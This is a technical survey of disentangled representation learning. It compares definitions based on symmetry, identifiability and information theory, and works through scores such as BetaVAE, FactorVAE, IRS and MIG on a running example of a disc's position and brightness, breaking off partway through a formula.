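# Disentangled representations: definitions, measures, identifiability and control

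## What is a disentangled representation?

A neural network turns each input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into lists of numbers, called representations, and computes its output from them. Researchers call a representation disentangled when different numbers in it track different properties of the data, so that a person or a program can read or change one property without changing the others. *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations* (Eastwood and Williams, 2018) describes a representation of face photographs with separate numbers for the size of the face, hairstyle, eye colour and expression. In an entangled representation, a single number responds to several properties.

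The field has no agreed definition of a disentangled representation. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) noted this, and *Transferring disentangled representations* (Dapueto, Noceti and Odone, 2024) noted it again. Most authors, however, share the intuition that a change in one underlying property of the data should change one part of the representation.

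### One example, three representations

Work on disentanglement starts from an assumption about how data are generated. In the version in *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026), some process first fixes the values of a few underlying quantities, the factors z. An unknown mixing function g then turns those values into an observation, x = g(z). The researcher trains a second function, the encoder f, that maps the observation to a list of numbers, f(x). Each number in the list is a code, although some papers, including *Measuring Disentanglement* (Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues, 2020), use "code" for the whole list.

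Take two independent factors, A and B, which both follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. To picture them, let every observation be an image of a pale disc on a black background. A sets how far the disc lies to the right or left of the centre, and B sets how much brighter or dimmer than average it is. The mixing function is the drawing program, and the encoder receives only pixels. Three encoders might return three different representations:

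| Representation | Codes | Disc on the left (A = −1, B = 2) | Disc on the right (A = 1, B = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | A; B | −1; 2 | 1; 2 |
| Rotated | (A+B)/√2; (A−B)/√2 | 0.71; −2.12 | 2.12; −0.71 |
| Split | positive part of A; negative part of A; B | 0; 1; 2 | 1; 0; 2 |

The rotated codes describe the same plane along axes turned by 45 degrees, with one axis also flipped. The split codes store position as two quantities, "how far right" and "how far left", one of which is always zero.

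All three representations contain the same information and differ only in how they arrange it. Adding the two rotated codes and dividing by √2 recovers A, and subtracting the second from the first and dividing by √2 recovers B. In the split representation, A is the first code minus the second. A decoder could redraw the image perfectly from any of the three, so we can't tell from the quality of the redrawn image which representation an encoder has found.

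A representation is disentangled only relative to a chosen set of factors, and which quantities count as factors depends on the level of description. Joshi and colleagues use the example of a circuit with a resistor, where the ambient temperature T, the resistance R, the current I and the voltage V all influence the sensor readings. An engineer can measure all four, but two physical laws relate them: R = R₀(1 + α(T − T₀)), where R₀ is the resistance at a reference temperature T₀ and α is a constant of the material, and V = IR. The four factors therefore have only two degrees of freedom. V is a real quantity that a learner could encode, but a code for only T and I is an equally valid description because they determine R and V. The disc example has a milder form of the same problem. If A and B were the disc's horizontal and vertical positions, its positions along the two diagonals would describe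 the image about as naturally, and one could call these rotated codes the true factors.

### Modularity, compactness and explicitness

*Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings With the F-Statistic Loss* (Ridgeway and Mozer, 2018) breaks the intuition into three properties. In a modular representation, each code conveys information about at most one factor. In a compact representation, each factor is associated with only one or a few codes. In an explicit representation, a simple mapping, such as a linear one, recovers the value of each factor from the codes.

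The aligned representation has all three properties. The rotated one is neither modular nor compact, because moving the disc changes both codes, and so does brightening it. The split representation is modular, because each of its codes depends on position alone or on brightness alone. But it is not compact by the strict standard of one code per factor, because position takes two codes. The "how far right" code is zero for every disc left of the centre, so locating those discs requires a second code.

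All three are explicit, because a weighted sum of codes recovers each factor. The raw pixels contain the position of the disc but are not explicit, because no weighted sum of pixels recovers it. Brightening the disc scales every such sum without moving the disc, so a program has to compute something more complicated to find the position.

Eastwood and Williams independently proposed almost the same criteria under other names. They called modularity "disentanglement", compactness "completeness", and the accuracy with which a predictor can recover the factors from the codes "informativeness". One of the standard scores keeps their terminology, so a high "disentanglement score" in a paper may mean only that the codes are modular.

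Researchers disagree about whether a disentangled representation must be compact. Ridgeway and Mozer argue that it need not be. For example, a single code for an object's orientation, running from 0 to 360 degrees, puts the nearly identical views at 1 and 359 degrees at opposite ends of the scale. The pair (sin θ, cos θ) keeps similar views close together but requires a second code. They also argue that a network allowed to store a factor redundantly has many equivalent solutions, so training is less likely to get stuck. Carbonneau and colleagues add that a single number is unlikely to capture a factor such as facial expression. These are good reasons not to insist on one code per factor, though Ridgeway and Mozer concede that a compact representation is easier for a person to interpret.

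Some language models have representations that resemble the split representation. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject domain and ran them through two models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. They applied sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's internal activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. Most features responded to only one property, but each property was present in many features. A simple classifier for a given property generally needed about ten features before its performance levelled off.

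### From factorial codes to factors of variation

The idea of a disentangled representation has roots in the study of perception. *Finding Minimum Entropy Codes* (Barlow, Kaushal and Mitchison, 1989) starts from the problem of deciding whether a sensory event reliably predicts reward or punishment, which requires knowing how often the event happens overall. If the variables of a sensory representation are independent, the probability of any logical combination of them can be calculated from their individual probabilities. For example, the probability that a disc is both bright and on the right is the probability of "bright" times the probability of "right", so it can be calculated without counting discs that are both.

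*Learning Factorial Codes by Predictability Minimization* (Schmidhuber, 1992) proposed a way for neural networks to learn representations of this kind, called factorial codes. These codes are invertible, meaning the input can be reconstructed from them, and their parts are statistically independent. The method pairs each coding unit with a predictor that estimates its output from those of all the other units. The predictors learn to reduce their errors while the coding units learn to increase them, until no unit's output carries information about another's. Schmidhuber expected such codes to speed up supervised learning and help separate the objects in an image.

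In *Redundancy reduction revisited* (2001), Barlow stressed that the recoding he had in mind need not lose information, but he gave up his earlier view that its purpose is economy. The two human optic nerves contain just over two million fibres, while the primary visual cortex alone has perhaps a billion neurons, so the brain hardly seems to be compressing. He concluded that coding should make hidden regularities explicit instead of eliminating them.

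Much of the modern programme's vocabulary comes from Bengio, Courville and Vincent's *Representation Learning* (2012). They wanted to disentangle the explanatory factors behind the data. In their example, an image results from the interaction of light sources, object shapes and materials, and shadows can look like object boundaries. They also distinguished disentangling from invariance. An encoder that returned only A would be invariant to brightness but useless for any task that concerned brightness. Since designers seldom know in advance which tasks a representation will serve, *Representation Learning* recommended separating as many factors as possible while discarding as little information as practical.

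### Independence, sparsity and modular networks

Because the field grew out of factorial codes, many authors equate disentanglement with statistical independence of the codes. *Disentangling Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders* (2018) describes this as the typical usage, and adds that much of the earlier work had a more ambitious aim, recovering the true factors. Codes can be independent without recovering these factors, as the rotated representation shows. Its codes have covariance (Var A − Var B)/2, which is zero, and jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent. Each code also has variance 1, so the rotated codes have exactly the same distribution as A and B, although each mixes the two. Conversely, the split codes are modular but dependent, since a positive value of "how far right" forces "how far left" to be zero.

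The gap widens when the factors are correlated. Suppose the discs on the right tend to be brighter, so that A and B, still jointly normal, have a correlation of 0.8. The aligned codes now have that correlation too. The rotated codes have variances of 1.8 and 0.2, but their covariance is still zero, so they remain independent. A training method that rewards independence will therefore favor the entangled representation. *On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data* (2020) states more generally that if the true factors are correlated and the model assumes independent codes, a disentangled representation never reaches the best possible fit to the data.

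Outside the laboratory, factors are usually correlated. Carbonneau and colleagues give the example of a set of fruit photographs, where the type of fruit and its colour are different concepts but one is informative about the other. *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support* (2022) calls the assumption of independent factors unrealistic and replaces it with a weaker one.

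Theorists disagree about whether the definition should require statistical independence. *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation* (2024) keeps that requirement and adds that each independent component of the data must match a single code. Matthes, Han and Shen (2025), in *Mechanistic Independence*, instead define factors by how they act on the observed variables, whatever their distribution. This approach is more natural for correlated data, because moving a disc and brightening it are different operations on the pixels however often they occur together. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (2024) supports it with a result on learned representations. The paper proves that, under a penalty on activity, the optimal representation is modular if the data include every combination of the factors' extreme values, even when the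 factors are statistically dependent.

Sparsity, the property that many codes are zero on any given input, is also distinct from disentanglement. Bengio and colleagues list it as a separate assumption, reasoning that only a few of the possible factors are relevant to any one observation, and they regard it as one of several aids to disentangling. But a sparse representation can still be entangled. Splitting each rotated code into its positive and negative parts gives four codes, two of which are zero for any given image. This representation is sparser than the aligned one, whose codes are almost never zero, but each of its codes still mixes position with brightness.

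The word "modularity" is also ambiguous, because engineers use it for networks whose weights or components form separate blocks. Two networks that share no weights could compute (A+B)/√2 and (A−B)/√2, which would make the system modular in its construction but entangled in its codes. Conversely, a single densely connected network can output A and B separately. Schmidhuber already allowed for this when he noted that the modules producing his independent codes may share hidden units.

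### What researchers hoped to gain

*Deep Learning of Representations* (2013) makes perhaps the boldest claim for disentanglement, that disentangling the underlying factors is almost like solving in advance any task relevant to the data. Later authors claim more specific benefits. In *Disentangled Representation Learning* (2022), Wang, Chen and colleagues list better explainability, controllability, robustness and generalisation, and Carbonneau and colleagues add fairness.

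The most direct benefit is easier interpretation. An analyst can label the first aligned code "position", and that label is correct for every image, whereas neither rotated code has a simple name.

Aligned codes can improve sample efficiency, meaning that a learner needs fewer examples. Suppose the data have a hundred factors and a new task depends on one of them. With aligned codes, the learner has to find one relevant input, whereas after a general rotation it has to estimate a hundred weights. This helps only learners that favour solutions with few inputs, so ordinary least-squares regression doesn't benefit and makes the same predictions from either representation.

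Disentangling should help transfer between tasks because different tasks often depend on overlapping factors, so what a system learns about a factor in one task can be reused in another. Bengio and colleagues supported this with two 2011 transfer-learning competitions, both won by representation-learning methods. Those wins support learned representations in general, but give little evidence about whether disentangling was the reason.

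The last hoped-for benefit is control. Locatello and colleagues cite work that expects disentangled representations to support interventions and answers to counterfactual questions, such as what the same image would look like with the disc elsewhere. Adding 1 to the first code and decoding the result moves the disc one unit to the right if the codes are aligned, but if they are rotated, it moves the disc by 0.71 and also brightens it by 0.71. The split representation is harder to judge, because moving a disc from left to right means lowering one code to zero and raising another. If someone raises "how far right" and leaves "how far left" positive, the decoder receives a combination that no real image produces, and its training does not determine what it will output.

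## How can disentanglement be defined precisely?

Intuitively, changing one factor should change one part of a disentangled representation. A precise definition must also specify what counts as a factor and what counts as a part. Some definitions derive the factors from the transformations that can happen in the world. Others take them to be the inputs of the mixing function, or a list of labelled concepts. The same representation can be disentangled under one definition and entangled under another.

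To compare the proposals in one notation, we write m = f ∘ g for the map from factors to codes, which applies the mixing function g and then the encoder f.

### Symmetries of a grid world

*Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (Higgins, Amos and colleagues, 2018) defines disentanglement through transformations. Its example is a grid world with one object, which can step left, right, up or down and change colour in steps around a circle of hues. If the object steps over one edge, it reappears at the opposite edge, so on a grid with N columns, N steps to the right return it to where it started.

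The transformations of this world form a group. A group is a set of operations with an associative rule for combining them, in which one operation changes nothing and every operation can be undone by an operation in the set. The group action specifies what each operation does to each state of the world. This group decomposes into subgroups for horizontal, vertical and hue shifts: G = Gx × Gy × Gc. The product sign means that every operation is a unique combination of one operation from each subgroup, and that operations from different subgroups give the same result in either order.

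A representation is disentangled with respect to this decomposition if it meets three conditions:

1. The group acts on the representation space Z as well as on the world.
2. The map m is equivariant, meaning that m(t·w) = t·m(w) for every operation t and every state w. Shifting the object and then encoding the image gives the same codes as encoding the image and then applying the shift to the codes.
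3. Z splits into subspaces Zx, Zy and Zc, and each subgroup changes only its own subspace.

The codes (column, row, hue) meet these conditions if the shifts wrap around in Z as they do on the grid. Higgins and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder on images of such a world. This kind of network compresses data into noisy codes and reconstructs the data from them. Its codes roughly matched column, row and hue, but they lay along straight lines and so did not wrap around.

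The linear version of the definition adds that each operation must act on its subspace as a matrix. Higgins and colleagues expect this to help an agent learn more efficiently what its actions do. Their linear representation of the grid world places each property on a circle, using complex numbers:

m(x, y, c) = (e^(2πix/N), e^(2πiy/N), e^(2πic/N))

A step to the right multiplies the first complex number by e^(2πi/N), which rotates it by one Nth of a full turn, and does not change the other two. Each complex number consists of two real numbers, so the three properties take six real codes.

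The extra codes are unavoidable. *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments* (Caselles-Dupré, Garcia-Ortiz and Filliat, 2019) proves that a world with only the two cyclic positions has no linear disentangled representation with two real codes, and constructs one with four. A linear operation on a single real code multiplies it by a constant. Since N steps must restore the original value, the constant can only be 1 or −1, so the code can distinguish at most two columns.

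### Rotations in three dimensions

The symmetry-based definition excludes some separations that seem natural. For example, it rules out representing an object's orientation by three codes, one for rotation about each of the axes x, y and z. If a turn about x changed only the first code and a turn about y only the second, the order of the two turns would not matter, but it does. A quarter turn about x moves an arrow from the z axis to the y axis, and a quarter turn about y then leaves it there. In the opposite order, the arrow ends up along the x axis.

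The rotations about each axis form a subgroup of SO(3), the group of all rotations in three dimensions. Together the three subgroups generate SO(3), but rotations about different axes do not commute, so SO(3) is not the direct product of the subgroups. Orientation must therefore occupy a single subspace that all rotations affect.

A representation can still separate orientation as a whole from other properties. Quessard, Barrett and Clements (2020), in *Learning Disentangled Representations and Group Structure of Dynamical Environments*, trained a network on sequences of teapot images that changed through 72-degree turns about the three axes and steps through five background colours. The network represented all the turns in the same three dimensions and did not use those dimensions for colour.

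The result depends on treating rotations as the factors. One could instead describe each orientation by yaw, pitch and roll and treat these angles as the factors. An encoder that returned the three angles would then have one code per factor, except at the few orientations where the angles are not unique. But turns about the three axes would not each change only one code, which limits the codes' usefulness as controls.

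### Choosing a decomposition

A group can have several decompositions, and Higgins and colleagues define disentanglement only relative to one of them. If the grid world's group is split into position and hue, the two position codes may share a subspace and mix freely. A finer split is sometimes possible too. With six columns, the remainders of the column number after division by 2 and by 3 together determine the column, so horizontal position could have two subspaces. (Higgins and colleagues illustrate this with a cycle of four, but that is a mistake: a single step has to be repeated four times to return to the start, whereas in a product of two cycles of two every operation undoes itself.)

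Other decompositions are plainly unwanted. Suppose there are as many hues as columns. "Step right" generates one subgroup, and "step right and advance the hue" generates another. Their product contains every combination of horizontal and hue shifts. The corresponding codes are x − c and c, modulo the number of columns. The first step changes only x − c, and the second changes only c. This representation satisfies all three conditions, although its first code mixes position with hue. Higgins and colleagues acknowledge that such unnatural decompositions exist, but they assume that the natural one is known and suggest that agents could discover it by acting in the world.

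*Disentangling by Subspace Diffusion* (2020) instead looks for the decomposition in the shape of the data. An arrow carried around a closed loop on a sphere, without being twisted, generally comes back pointing in another direction. If some set of directions in a space never mixes with the others on any loop, the space is a product of two smaller spaces. The method uses random walks on the data to estimate which directions stay separate. On a flat plane, however, every arrow comes back unchanged, so the test cannot distinguish one pair of axes from another.

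*Disentanglement by means of action-induced representations* (Muñoz-Gil, Poulsen Nautrup et al., 2026) ties the decomposition to the available experiments. Predicting each experiment's outcome uses some of the codes, and the outcome must determine those codes. For example, suppose one experiment measures an object's weight, which depends only on its mass, and another measures the force on it in an electric field, which depends only on its charge. If the experiments can be done separately, the codes (mass, charge) qualify but (mass, mass + charge) do not, because predicting the electric force would take both codes and one force cannot determine two numbers. If the electric force can be measured only together with the weight, (mass, mass + charge) also qualify. Properties are therefore separable only as far as the experiments distinguish them. This seems better grounded than assuming a natural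 decomposition, but it requires data from the right experiments.

### Why learning requires interaction

Caselles-Dupré and colleagues proved that a collection of still images does not contain enough information to satisfy the symmetry-based definition, because the definition refers to transformations. For example, two worlds may have the same three hues, but the action "next hue" cycles through red, green and blue in one and through red, blue and green in the other. Both worlds can produce exactly the same set of images, so a learner cannot tell from the images which action is correct. It needs transitions, each consisting of an image, the action taken and the next image.

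The theorem concerns the encoder and action together, so it does not rule out finding codes from still images. In the same study, a network trained on still images recovered the object's two coordinates, and a second network then learned from transitions how the actions change those coordinates.

Nearby positions look alike in still images, which gives a model a clue to how they are arranged. Quessard and colleagues removed this clue by replacing each image with a list of zeros and a single 1 marking the object's cell. Variational autoencoders trained on these lists found no structure, whereas a method trained on sequences of actions recovered the grid and its wrap-around. They also added a penalty for actions that rotated more than one plane of the representation. On a 10 × 10 grid, vertical steps then rotated one plane by 36 degrees, a tenth of a full turn, and horizontal steps rotated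 a separate plane by the same angle.

Groups cannot describe irreversible actions, such as an agent eating an item (an example from Caselles-Dupré and colleagues). *Algebras of actions in an agent's representations of the world* (Dean, Alonso and Mondragón, 2023) therefore starts from a graph of states joined by arrows labelled with actions. It derives the algebra of the actions from this graph, whether or not that algebra is a group, and extends equivariance and disentanglement to any such algebra.

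### Recovery up to an allowed transformation

*Commutativity and Disentanglement from the Manifold Perspective* (2022) proves that when a product of continuous symmetry groups acts smoothly on the data, there are coordinates around every data point that split in the same way as the group. In identifiability theory, the coordinates are the given factors z, and the question is whether the encoder recovers them.

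In the formulation that Joshi and colleagues use, an encoder identifies the factors up to a class of transformations if f ∘ g = h for some h in that class. Encoding an observation must return the factors themselves, changed at most in ways that the researcher has agreed to tolerate. Three classes are standard. The last column of the table applies them to the disc with position A and brightness B:

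| Class | Allowed transformation | Example of codes |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation and rescaling | h(z) = PDz, with P a permutation matrix and D a diagonal matrix of non-zero scales | −2B; 3A |
| One-variable nonlinear change | h(z) = (h₁(z_π(1)), …, h_d(z_π(d))), with π a permutation and each h_j smooth and invertible | sinh B; tanh A |
| Affine mixing | h(z) = Mz + b, with M an invertible matrix | (A+B)/√2; (A−B)/√2 |

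If the codes match the true factors up to permutation and rescaling, adding a fixed amount to the position code moves the disc the same distance wherever it is. If each code is a nonlinear function of a single factor, the position code still depends on position alone, but equal steps in the code can move the disc unequal distances. Affine mixing preserves all the information but can make every code depend on every factor, so a theorem that guarantees recovery only up to affine mixing does not guarantee a disentangled representation.

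The equation f ∘ g = h describes a single encoder. Identifiability means that every model that meets the stated assumptions and reproduces the data distribution satisfies this equation for some h in the class. This requires substantial assumptions about the factors or the mixing function, because unlabelled data alone do not guarantee it.

All three classes assume that there are as many codes as factors. When the numbers differ, Joshi and colleagues look for a subset of codes, one for each recovered factor, that satisfies the equation. By this criterion, the split representation, which stores "how far right" and "how far left" separately, recovers brightness but not position, because neither position code determines A by itself.

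Matthes and colleagues use a more permissive condition. They divide the representation into blocks and assign each factor to exactly one block, which may depend only on the factors assigned to it. Disentanglement is full if every block has one factor and partial if some have several. A factor can have several dimensions, as orientation does. They also state the condition for the decoder, which must reconstruct the observation that the factors produced from the blocks. This covers cases where different factor values give the same observation, such as when two identical discs swap places and no encoder can detect the swap from the image.

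### Information shared between codes and concepts

Do and Tran (2019), in *Theory and Evaluation Metrics for Learning Disentangled Representations*, build their definition from two quantities of information theory. The entropy H(u) measures the uncertainty about a variable u. The mutual information I(u; v) measures how much knowing v reduces that uncertainty. For an observation x, a code zᵢ and a labelled concept yₖ, they define three properties:

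- **Informativeness:** I(x; zᵢ) is large, so the code carries much information about the observation.
- **Separability:** two codes share no information about x. A code is fully separable if it is statistically independent of all the other codes together, so that I(zᵢ; z_≠i) = 0.
- **Interpretability:** I(zᵢ; yₖ) = H(zᵢ) = H(yₖ), so the code and the concept determine each other.

A code, or a group of codes, is fully disentangled with respect to a concept if it is fully separable and fully interpretable. Do and Tran included interpretability because codes can be independent and informative without corresponding to any human concept, as with the rotated codes.

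Do and Tran also criticise Eastwood and Williams's criteria for comparing codes only with a known list of factors. A code could score perfectly and still carry information about something missing from the list. The requirement H(zᵢ) = H(yₖ) rules this out, because any additional information would make the code's entropy larger than the concept's.

### Modularity and explicitness as logical conditions

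*A Category-theoretical Meta-analysis of Definitions of Disentanglement* (Zhang and Sugiyama, 2023) reduces several of these proposals to two conditions on m, modularity and explicitness. Modularity requires m to be a product function, so that each code is a function of its corresponding factor alone. Explicitness requires that some function can recover the factors from the codes. This is weaker than the usual sense of explicitness, because that function can be arbitrarily complicated.

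*Enriching Disentanglement* (Zhang and Sugiyama, 2023) illustrates the first condition with two binary factors. If m maps (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) to (a,c), (a,d), (b,c) and (b,d), it is a product function. If m maps them to (1,2), (3,4), (5,6) and (7,8), it is not a product function, because the first code takes four values while the first factor takes only two.

Neither modularity nor explicitness is enough alone. An encoder that returns the same codes for every input is modular, but its codes contain no information about the input, and the rotated representation is explicit but not modular. Requiring only that each factor be readable from its own code is also not enough, because an encoder could satisfy that by copying all the factors into every code.

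Together, the two conditions imply that each factor can be read from its own code. Suppose two values of the first factor gave the same first code. If the second factor is fixed, the second code is also the same by modularity, so two different combinations of factor values have identical codes, which contradicts explicitness. The argument requires that every combination of factor values can occur, as Zhang and Sugiyama assume. If two values of the first factor never occurred with the same value of the second, an encoder could merge them in the first code and still be explicit.

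The symmetry-based definition fits into this framework as a form of modularity, but Zhang and Sugiyama point out that it has no counterpart of explicitness. The constant encoder therefore satisfies it, with a group action that leaves the single point of Z fixed. Quessard and colleagues exclude this case by requiring each subgroup to have some effect on its own subspace. This requirement is still not quite enough, because with an even number of columns, a code that recorded only whether the column was odd or even would change correctly with every step but lose most of the information about position.

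A logical condition can only be true or false. *Enriching Disentanglement* converts such a condition into a score by replacing equality with a distance, "and" with addition, "for all" with an average or a maximum, and "there exists" with the lowest achievable value. A score of zero guarantees that the condition holds.

### Where the definitions disagree

The disc example shows how the definitions differ. The last column concerns aligned codes when position and brightness have a correlation of 0.8.

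| Definition | Rotated codes | Split codes | Aligned codes, correlated factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetry-based (Higgins and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Recovery up to permutation and rescaling (Joshi and colleagues) | No | Brightness only | Yes |
| Recovery up to affine mixing (Joshi and colleagues) | Yes | Brightness only | Yes |
| Recovery by blocks (Matthes and colleagues) | No | Yes | Yes |
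| Separable and interpretable (Do and Tran) | No | Yes, as a group | No |
| Modular and explicit (Zhang and Sugiyama) | No | Yes | Yes |

Most of the definitions allow a factor to have several codes, and the linear grid world gives a good reason to allow this. The drawback is that some combinations of codes may be meaningless, as with the split codes. Zhang and Sugiyama describe an encoder that stores the same factor twice in one block. It is modular and explicit, but changing only one copy produces a result that corresponds to no value of the factor. They suggest also requiring that every combination of codes correspond to some combination of factors, a stricter test that the split codes fail.

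There is a sharper disagreement about whether the axes must be unique. In the rotated representation, moving the disc changes both codes by equal amounts, and brightening it changes them by equal and opposite amounts. Position and brightness therefore have separate subspaces, which are the diagonals of the code plane. Higgins and colleagues explicitly accept this, as their subspaces need not line up with individual codes. Tonnaer, Pérez Rey and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying and Learning Linear Symmetry-Based Disentanglement*, therefore search for a suitable change of basis before computing their score. For each subgroup, they isolate the variation that its transformations cause and find the directions in which the codes vary most. This works when the transformations are known. For someone who doesn't know them and wants to read single codes, the rotated representation is still entangled,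 and the recovery definitions with fixed axes are more useful.

Correlated factors are most troublesome for definitions that require independent codes. If position and brightness have a correlation of 0.8, they share −½ log₂(1 − 0.8²), or about 0.74 bits of information. Invertible changes to each variable don't alter this amount, so no pair of codes can be both independent and fully interpretable for both factors. Do and Tran recognise this problem, giving the example that men often have both beards and short hair, and recommend isolating the factors and learning one at a time.

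*Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2024) offers a better solution. A code for the shape of a banana inevitably carries information about colour, because most bananas are yellow, so the paper considers what information the code adds once the shape is known. A code Z is minimal for a factor Y if I(Z; X | Y) = 0, meaning that Z adds no information about the observation X once Y is known. It is sufficient if I(Y; X | Z) = 0, meaning that X adds no information about Y once Z is known. A representation is disentangled if each factor has a code, or a group of codes, that is both minimal and sufficient for it. The aligned codes pass this test whatever the correlation, but the first rotated code fails because someone who knows the disc's position can work out its brightness from (A+B)/√2.

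The symmetry-based, recovery and logical definitions avoid the problem because they do not use probabilities. For the same reason, they do not depend on how the factors are distributed. Zhang and Sugiyama warn that definitions based on mutual information assume a fixed distribution of factors, so the same encoder can satisfy such a definition on the training data and violate it on test data where the factors are correlated differently.

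None of these definitions explains where the factors come from when nobody has labelled them. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) shows that if the factors may be dependent and there are no further constraints, several sets of factors can account for the same data equally well. Without a unique set of underlying factors, the question of whether an encoder has recovered them has no definite answer.

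## What do the measures of disentanglement and modularity compute?

Definitions of disentanglement are yes-or-no, but trained encoders almost never meet them exactly, so researchers compare encoders with scores. Nearly all the scores are computed from a set of observations, with the true factor values and the encoder's codes for each one.

Carbonneau and colleagues sort the scores into three families. Intervention-based scores measure which codes stay constant when a factor is held fixed. Information-based scores estimate how much information each code contains about each factor. Predictor-based scores measure which codes a program uses after it is trained to predict the factors from the codes. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) instead divides the scores into those that need interventions and those computed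 by filling in a matrix, with one entry for every pair of factor and code, and reducing it to a single number. How to fill in the matrix and how to reduce it are separate choices, and Locatello and colleagues also computed hybrid scores that combine the matrix from one standard score with the reduction from another.

Research on identifiability mostly uses two other measures, the mean correlation coefficient (MCC) and the R² of a linear probe.

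In the formulas below, z₁, …, z_K are the factors and c₁, …, c_L are the codes. The disc has K = 2 factors, position A and brightness B. The aligned and rotated representations have L = 2 codes, and the split one has L = 3. The worked values assume unlimited data and exact estimates.

### Holding a factor fixed

Higgins and colleagues introduced the BetaVAE score in 2017 together with the β-VAE, a variational autoencoder with a heavier penalty on its codes. The score is the accuracy of a classifier that guesses which factor the researcher held fixed:

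1. Pick a factor at random and draw pairs of observations that share its value but otherwise vary freely.
2. For each pair, compute the absolute difference between the two values of every code.
3. Average these differences over the pairs. The average is one training example, and its label is the fixed factor.
4. Repeat many times, train a linear classifier on the examples and measure its accuracy on new ones.

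Locatello and colleagues used 64 pairs per example, 10,000 training examples and 5,000 test examples.

If two discs share a position, their aligned position codes are the same and their brightness codes generally differ, so the classifier is always right. Its accuracy is also 1 with the split codes. If two discs differ by Δ only in brightness or only in position, both of their rotated codes differ by |Δ|/√2. The classifier therefore can't distinguish the two cases, and its accuracy is 1/2, which is chance.

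Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, pointed out that this score can be perfect even when one factor is missing from the representation. Suppose an encoder returns only A and ignores brightness. A zero difference then means that position was fixed, and a nonzero difference means that brightness was fixed, so the classifier is always right. They also disliked that the result could depend on the linear classifier's training.

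Their replacement, the FactorVAE score, has no classifier to tune. *Hyperprior Induced Unsupervised Disentanglement of Latent Representations* (2018) sets it out as a recipe, in essence as follows:

1. Pick a factor k, fix its value and draw a batch of observations in which all the other factors vary.
2. Divide each code by its standard deviation over a large sample, so that codes on different scales become comparable.
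3. Find the code d that varies least within the batch and record the pair (d, k) as a vote.
4. After many batches, count the votes V(d, k) and assign each code to the factor that gave it most votes.
5. Draw N new batches and compute how often this assignment names the right factor:

FactorVAE score = (1/N) Σₙ 1[kₙ = argmaxⱼ V(dₙ, j)]

The bracket equals 1 when the guess is right and 0 otherwise. *Hyperprior Induced Unsupervised Disentanglement of Latent Representations* uses 800 votes and batches of 200 images, whereas Locatello and colleagues used 10,000 votes and batches of 64. The encoder that ignores brightness now scores 1/2, because its only code gets every vote whichever factor is fixed. The three disc representations again score 1 if aligned, 1/2 if rotated and 1 if split.

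Chance accuracy is 1/K for both scores, so a raw value of 0.5 is no better than chance with two factors but well above it with ten. Carbonneau and colleagues suggest using the chance level to rescale the scores. The natural formula, (accuracy − 1/K)/(1 − 1/K), gives the rotated codes a score of 0. The split codes get a full FactorVAE score even though two of them encode position, which conflicts with Ridgeway and Mozer's description of the score as covering compactness as well as modularity. Carbonneau and colleagues likewise found that both scores were still 1 in tests where every factor had two or four identical codes.

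The interventional robustness score (IRS) measures how far a code can be pushed by factors that it should ignore. As Locatello and colleagues describe it, the researcher sets one factor zᵢ and records the average representation, then also sets a second factor zⱼ and measures how far the representation moves. The score takes the largest movement over all values of zⱼ and averages it over the values of zᵢ. For a single code c it can be written as

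IRS = 1 − E[max over zⱼ of |E(c | zᵢ) − E(c | zᵢ, zⱼ)|] / M,

where the outer average runs over zᵢ and M is the largest movement possible when no factor is held fixed. Because of the maximum, a nuisance factor that disturbs the code only at rare values still lowers the score.

The aligned position code doesn't move when brightness changes, so its IRS is 1. Each split code also has an IRS of 1. For the rotated codes, we have to limit both factors to a common range, say −r to r, because otherwise the codes' movement has no maximum. Brightness can move the code (A+B)/√2 by at most r/√2 when A is fixed, compared with 2r/√2 when neither factor is fixed, so the IRS is 1 − 1/2 = 0.5.

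Computing these scores requires no assumption about the shape of the relation between codes and factors, but it does require many observations that have the same value of a chosen factor. A simulator can produce these on demand. With an ordinary labelled data set, the researcher has to group similar values into bins, and some bins may contain too few observations.

### Measuring shared information

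Information-based scores fill the matrix with I(zₖ; cᵢ), the mutual information between factor zₖ and code cᵢ. In the usual implementation, one cuts each variable into bins and counts how often each pair of bins occurs together:

I(z; c) = Σ P(a, b) log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))],

where the sum runs over bins a of the factor and bins b of the code. Locatello and colleagues used 10,000 observations and 20 bins.

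The mutual information gap (MIG) reads the matrix one factor at a time. It takes the most informative code for a factor, subtracts the information in the runner-up and divides by the entropy of the factor, H(zₖ), which is the most that any code could reveal:

MIG = (1/K) Σₖ [I(zₖ; c_best) − I(zₖ; c_second)] / H(zₖ)

The MIG therefore measures compactness. For the aligned codes, the gap is 1 for both factors. The two rotated codes are equally informative about A and equally informative about B, so the MIG is 0. In the split representation, "how far right" and "how far left" are equally informative about position, while brightness has a single code. The gaps are therefore 0 and 1, and the MIG is 0.5.

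A code can carry a second factor without lowering the MIG. Carbonneau and colleagues describe two repairs. MIG-sup computes the gap from the other side, between the two factors about which a code is most informative. JEMMIG replaces the gap by

H(zₖ, c_best) − I(zₖ; c_best) + I(zₖ; c_second),

where lower is better. Anything in the best code other than zₖ adds to the joint entropy H(zₖ, c_best) and so makes the result worse.

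The modularity score of Ridgeway and Mozer also works code by code. It compares the code's actual information with an ideal template that keeps the largest entry and sets all the others to zero. If mᵢₖ = I(zₖ; cᵢ) and θᵢ is the largest of these values for code cᵢ, the deviation from the template is

δᵢ = Σ mᵢₖ² / [θᵢ² (K − 1)],

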